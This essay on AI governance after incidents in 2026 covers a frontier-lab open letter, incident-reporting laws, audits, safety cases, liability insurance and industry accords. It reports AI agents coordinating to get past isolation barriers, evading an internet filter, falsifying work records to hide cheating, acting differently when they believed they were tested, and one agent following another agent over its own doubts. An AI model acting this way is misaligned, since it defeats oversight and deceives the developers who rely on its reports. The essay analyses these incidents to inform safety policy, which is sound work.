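On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

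Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the open letter, according to Fortune (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. He quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division signed. The letter shows that many senior people are worried, but not what most employees think.

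Many signatories blame competition. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that it seems to force AI companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that no company can slow down unless all of them do. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expects American companies to reach an agreement fairly easily, but fears an arms race with China.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if they cooperated. A great deal of money also depends on rapid progress. According to Axios, investors link roughly 40% of the stock market to AI.

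The problem resembles free riding in climate policy, and the request resembles the 1965 report to President Johnson, which asked for research but no restrictions. However, far fewer organisations build the most capable AI than burn fossil fuels, and many of their leaders already say they might need to slow down. The small number of developers makes AI more like CFCs, where a handful of companies controlled most production. The motives differ, though, because DuPont could expect to profit from selling substitutes, while no AI developer has a safer product that would replace the income it lost by slowing down.

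The claim that nobody can slow down alone is also too strong. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack while its rivals carried on. But a pause of weeks after an embarrassing accident sets a company back much less than an open-ended one, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

Soares thinks the letter is too mild. He argues that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2% or 90%, and that nobody would begin by praising its benefits for commuters. He also doubts that security measures would work against self-improving machines. Mowshowitz shares some of these concerns but thinks fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

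Signatories have different reservations. Dawn Song of Meta warns that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warns that many proposals would concentrate power in a few hands. They signed because they think an arrangement invented during a crisis would be worse.

### Where AI differs from older technologies

A company can withdraw an AI model from its own computers much faster than a factory can recover escaped gas. OpenAI isolated the model behind the Hugging Face attack soon after discovering what it had done. This makes early mistakes easier to correct, but only while no one else has a copy of the model. OpenAI expects other models to reach similar abilities soon, including openly released ones, which nobody could recall. Withdrawing software also does not undo its effects. The package that Mythos 5 published was available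 for only about an hour, but by then the model had obtained a security company's passwords through it.

An AI system can also look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Methyl isocyanate escaped from tank 610 because of heat and pressure, and it could not have searched the plant for an open valve. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

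1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The successful agent can then tell the others. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the actual chance of a success might be lower, but testing a single agent could still make a weak barrier look safe. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also tampered with records of their work to hide their cheating. Greenblatt found false outputs in more than 7% of the records, though the ones he describes were easy to notice and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

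However, unlike a gas, an AI system can be trained to respect its safeguards. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, and Anthropic's newest model stopped unprompted. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so a monitor could have read their plans. But these advantages are unreliable. One OpenAI agent had doubts about running unauthorised code, then went ahead because another agent told it to.

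The lack of a settled theory makes AI harder to test than a boiler. A boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but Mythos 5 published its package because it believed it was being tested. Another model might behave well because it believes it is being tested, then behave badly afterwards. Xerxes Dotiwalla, a Google employee who signed the letter, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will continue to do so when it matters. This is a strong reason to be cautious about relying on tests, and better theory would help more than adding tests.

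Finally, private companies lead AI development, while the US government built Bravo. Companies are under pressure to hurry because they need to win customers and satisfy investors, and they usually learn of accidents before any regulator does. But a government can regulate a company more easily than its own secret weapons programme. After Bravo, American officials announced that the exposed islanders were well. OpenAI, by contrast, published a technical report and gave outside researchers its agents' written reasoning, although OpenAI and the researchers agreed together on the scope of the investigation. Private control therefore makes haste more likely but does not necessarily make secrecy worse.

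### Warning shots or ordinary security lapses

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses the same phrase for the year's incidents and argues that essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop their models from going rogue.

The incidents can also look like ordinary security lapses. Claude got into its targets with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Human criminals have done far more damage. The 2022 attack on the Australian insurer Medibank exposed data on about 9.7 million people, while the agent in the Medicare system apparently saw no personal records.

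Each company has a reason to prefer its own description. Calling an attack a warning shot draws attention to how powerful the model is and away from the monitors that were not running, while calling it an operational failure protects the model's reputation. Asking what would have prevented each incident is more useful than choosing between these descriptions.

An ordinary lapse explains most of what happened in the tests at Irregular, though not Opus 4.7's decision to continue. If somebody had checked that the machines were offline, the models could not have reached anyone. A lapse explains the Hugging Face attack much less well, because OpenAI had isolated and tested its machines, and hundreds of agents worked together to get around the barrier without any person directing them. Better monitoring might have stopped them, but a fault that needs constant monitoring is more serious than a failure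 to disconnect a machine.

Neither reading depends on whether the agents meant any harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the designers of Castle Bravo did not mean to harm the people of Rongelap.

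## Safeguards borrowed from older industries for AI

After the break-ins of 2026, American politicians and AI companies looked to safeguards that airlines, accountants and nuclear plants had used for decades. As of December 2026, several AI versions are law or company policy, but most of the newest either have not taken effect or are not binding.

### Accident and near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

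Since 1976 NASA has run a voluntary, confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before passing on warnings. Anyone who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days usually escapes a penalty. Accidents are different: airlines must report them to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes but writes no rules, so it can freely criticise the regulator that writes them.

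Flying has become much safer. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, almost sixteen years passed before another American passenger airline accident killed more than one person. Better engines, collision alarms and training also helped, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from incident reporting.

Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. Those sixteen years ended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 very close passes near the same airport in just over three years.

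AI developers now face several reporting deadlines, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describe:

| Rule | Usual deadline | Most urgent cases | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | voluntary way of meeting a binding law |
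| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). OpenAI discovered a break-in at an Australian government website on 11 August 2026 and took 30 days to notify the agency that ran it. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 14 August. But companies send the New York report to the state, so the Australian agency might still have waited to hear about the break-in.

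California's law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer was not deliberately testing for it. Most near misses would fall outside this definition, even though knowing about the United crew's near miss could have saved the TWA flight.

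New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small relative to revenue, because the law's heavier duties apply only to developers that make more than $500 million a year. For them, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Like Bryant and May, a developer might find it cheaper to hide an incident than to report it.

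One New York rule well suited to the accidents of 2026 requires large developers to give the state a summary, every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

AI still has nothing like the National Transportation Safety Board. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have formed a group that plans to investigate the causes of AI failures. The group would rely on contacts in industry and government, whereas the Board has its own engineers and can demand evidence. States may not see each other's AI safety reports, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide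 Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

### Outside inspection and audit

Investors rely on outside auditors to check a company's figures, but the company pays those auditors, which is an obvious weakness. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, which also earned large consulting fees from it, had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors.

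Some of the best evidence on auditing comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal, at least when the auditor is measuring something as definite as smoke.

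Three American states have taken up audits for AI. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and includes independent audits of whether developers comply with its safety rules. Utah is still considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies pick their own auditors, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

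Two California laws, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to be audited. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

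Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability. It also reports that Newsom ordered officials nine days later to move some deadlines up by about a year and to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing.

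In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a thorough audit, in which auditors would see confidential information, interview staff and check a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. An audit of released products alone would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

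Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much an outsider can rely on them. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Even a good audit could become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, so Brundage and colleagues also propose continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

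These recommendations are sensible, although several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The access the proposal calls for would have let METR and Redwood Research judge OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the state laws will survive

Congress could still cancel much of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to her changes.

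Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes her version more likely. But a privacy campaigner and a Utah legislator who debated the question on 1 December both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. The third speaker, Matt Schruers of a technology trade group, expected some progress and warned that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His concern is reasonable for AI law in general, but it is a weak objection to New York's heavier duties, which do not apply to small businesses.

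### Proof of safety before operation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators have to write one before they run a reactor, and the regulator can refuse permission if it finds the argument weak. For example, an operator might claim that the reactor will shut down even if one control system fails. It would argue that a second system can shut the reactor down independently, and give test results for both. The regulator could then ask whether a single power cut would disable both.

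Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. No British platform has had a comparable disaster since, though such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. A safety case can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case was written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and that it missed the hazard that destroyed the plane.

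No American law requires a safety case for AI. Xinhua reports that in September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Under such requirements, a developer's duties would depend on what its model can do. The requirements would resemble nuclear licensing if the developer had to make a safety case for each dangerous ability and an outside body could reject that case.

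California and New York make large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Unlike a safety case, which has to show that one particular system is safe enough, a framework describes what a company does about risk in general. New York also requires a report on each new model, but the developer can publish it on the day of release, so nobody has to approve the model first. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

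The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice sets out how. Before putting a model on the market, they must write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimates when a model might reach it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order its withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is up to $15 million, compared with $1 million for a first fine in New York.

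China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Since 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mainly checks for problems with content, such as discrimination or conflict with "core socialist values", and was not designed to prevent catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risks.

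Most of these rules apply when a developer releases a model. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs permission before loading the fuel. The AI accidents of 2026 happened during tests, so a safety case that covered only release would have come too late to prevent them.

The other difficulty is that test results may be unreliable evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, makes this point in an article summarised in AFPBB News' *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026). He wants AI companies to have backup safeguards like those of airlines and nuclear plants, so that one human mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. He also says that the industry cannot yet define alignment, or making AI act according to human values. Until it can, a developer could make a convincing safety case for a model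 that is kept isolated and monitored, but hardly for one that is trusted without supervision.

### Liability and insurance

A company that can go bankrupt has too little reason to prevent very large accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The average damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its average loss is only $200 million a year. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society $1 billion a year but save the developer only $100 million, so the developer would lose money by taking it.

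Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer has to insure the full $200 billion, a fair premium is $2 billion a year, and it falls to $1 billion once the insurer sees that the precaution is in place. The developer then gains $500 million by taking the precaution. But if the insurer cannot tell, the premium stays at $2 billion either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than before because the insurer will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

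The United States has insured nuclear plants in a similar way since 1957. The operator alone is financially responsible for an accident, even if someone else was at fault. Each plant must carry insurance, and if its coverage runs out, the owners of all the other plants contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that amount. The insurers' engineers inspect the plants regularly.

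Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same arrangement for AI. Developers would pay for a catastrophic accident, up to a cap, even if nobody proved them careless, and they would have to carry insurance. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have caused a catastrophe. Trout expects compulsory insurance to correct for developers' optimism, since those that most underestimate the danger may grow fastest.

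Trout argues that a liability cap favors the industry less than it seems to, because bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. Japan's experience after Fukushima supports this. Japanese law set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the operator could not pay and the state had to take control of it. However, the accident cost about ten times as much as the American scheme could provide, so a cap can still leave taxpayers or victims with most of the bill.

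Insurers have not always made the companies they cover safer. They have sometimes underpriced cover to win business, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers do more good than harm when they monitor companies closely enough to outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Trout concludes that this is most likely for catastrophes that harm bystanders, because the market already gives companies some reason to protect their own customers but less to protect others.

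Insurers would probably not achieve this for AI without government help. Trout recommends a law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. A single insurer could pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do, without competitors benefiting for free.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. The argument about incentives is sound, but a mutual insurer with half a dozen members would struggle to spread the risk. A single contractor exposed three developers to accidents in 2026, and a shared fault could produce several claims at once. The nuclear record is also harder to interpret because the plants had strict government inspectors as well as insurers.

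As of December 2026, no AI developer has to carry such insurance. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force's wider report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

### Agreements among competitors

American nuclear utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the accident at Three Mile Island. It visits plants and spreads good practice. It usually keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and the government regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. In his 2024 paper, Trout attributes INPO's success to pressure from other utilities, the public trust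 they all depended on, and the constant threat of government action. But AI developers compete for customers, while most of these utilities had local monopolies and so didn't lose customers by spending more on safety.

The nearest AI equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to ensure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors and form the teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The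 board committees aim to meet by the same January date.

The accord therefore has deadlines, but no inspectors from rival companies and no regulator to receive warnings that a company ignores. It might gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies and can act against deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might be deceiving its customers.

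Earlier promises have a mixed record. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition had made the promise hard to keep because a company that pauses can fall behind.

Both leading companies nevertheless stopped some work later that year. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got around an internet filter during training. According to the Associated Press, the company then paused training and other work with its most capable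 models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests.

All these pauses came after a company's own systems had misbehaved, whereas Anthropic's original pledge covered dangers that had not yet appeared. Each company also chose when its pause began and ended.

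Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Letting in outside evaluators is a useful step that each company can take without waiting for its rivals.

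### Agreements between rival states

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Official talks had resumed only in May, after a break that began in 2024. The channel requires little of either side and could stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build.

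*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which explain why international cooperation on safeguards would be hard. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to preserve America's lead. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else. Another work finds that countries can share complex safety technology only if they trust each other, because the details may reveal secrets.

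Many writers have proposed an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear material. Most of the studies in the review doubt that the nuclear agency could be copied without changes. Inspectors can weigh uranium but not software, private companies do most AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Counting advanced chips might be more practical, since few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and they would no longer be a bottleneck once someone had released a finished model for others to copy.

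The studies that Hatz reviews are much more optimistic about domestic safety rules, such as incident reporting, audits and a regulator with technical staff. A country can adopt these rules without a rival's consent, and the case for them also draws on aviation, medicines and finance, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb. However, the review covers researchers' beliefs, and nobody has yet measured whether these rules prevent AI accidents.

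### Industries that had decades to learn

Critics can object that the older safeguards took decades and many deaths to develop. Airlines had been carrying passengers for half a century before NASA began collecting reports of near misses, and the details of a modern aircraft inspection reflect earlier failures. AI has no such record. Schruers says lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. A law that copied the form of an aviation or nuclear rule without the knowledge behind it might produce paperwork like the Nimrod's safety case.

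The objection is right about technical standards but much weaker about organisational rules. Engineers needed accidents to learn which bolts crack. But rules that protect people who report mistakes, or that keep a company from choosing a friendly auditor, depend on how people behave, including people at AI companies. Governments have also acted before a disaster. The US Congress passed the nuclear insurance law in 1957, before the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear power plant began operating.

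Waiting for the science of AI safety to mature would also slow its progress, because regulators can learn which failures matter only if somebody collects incident reports. Reporting under New York's law will start in January 2027, although the law's definition of an incident may need to be broadened. The argument for waiting is strongest for safety cases, because no regulator can yet say what evidence would be enough to show that a highly capable model is safe.
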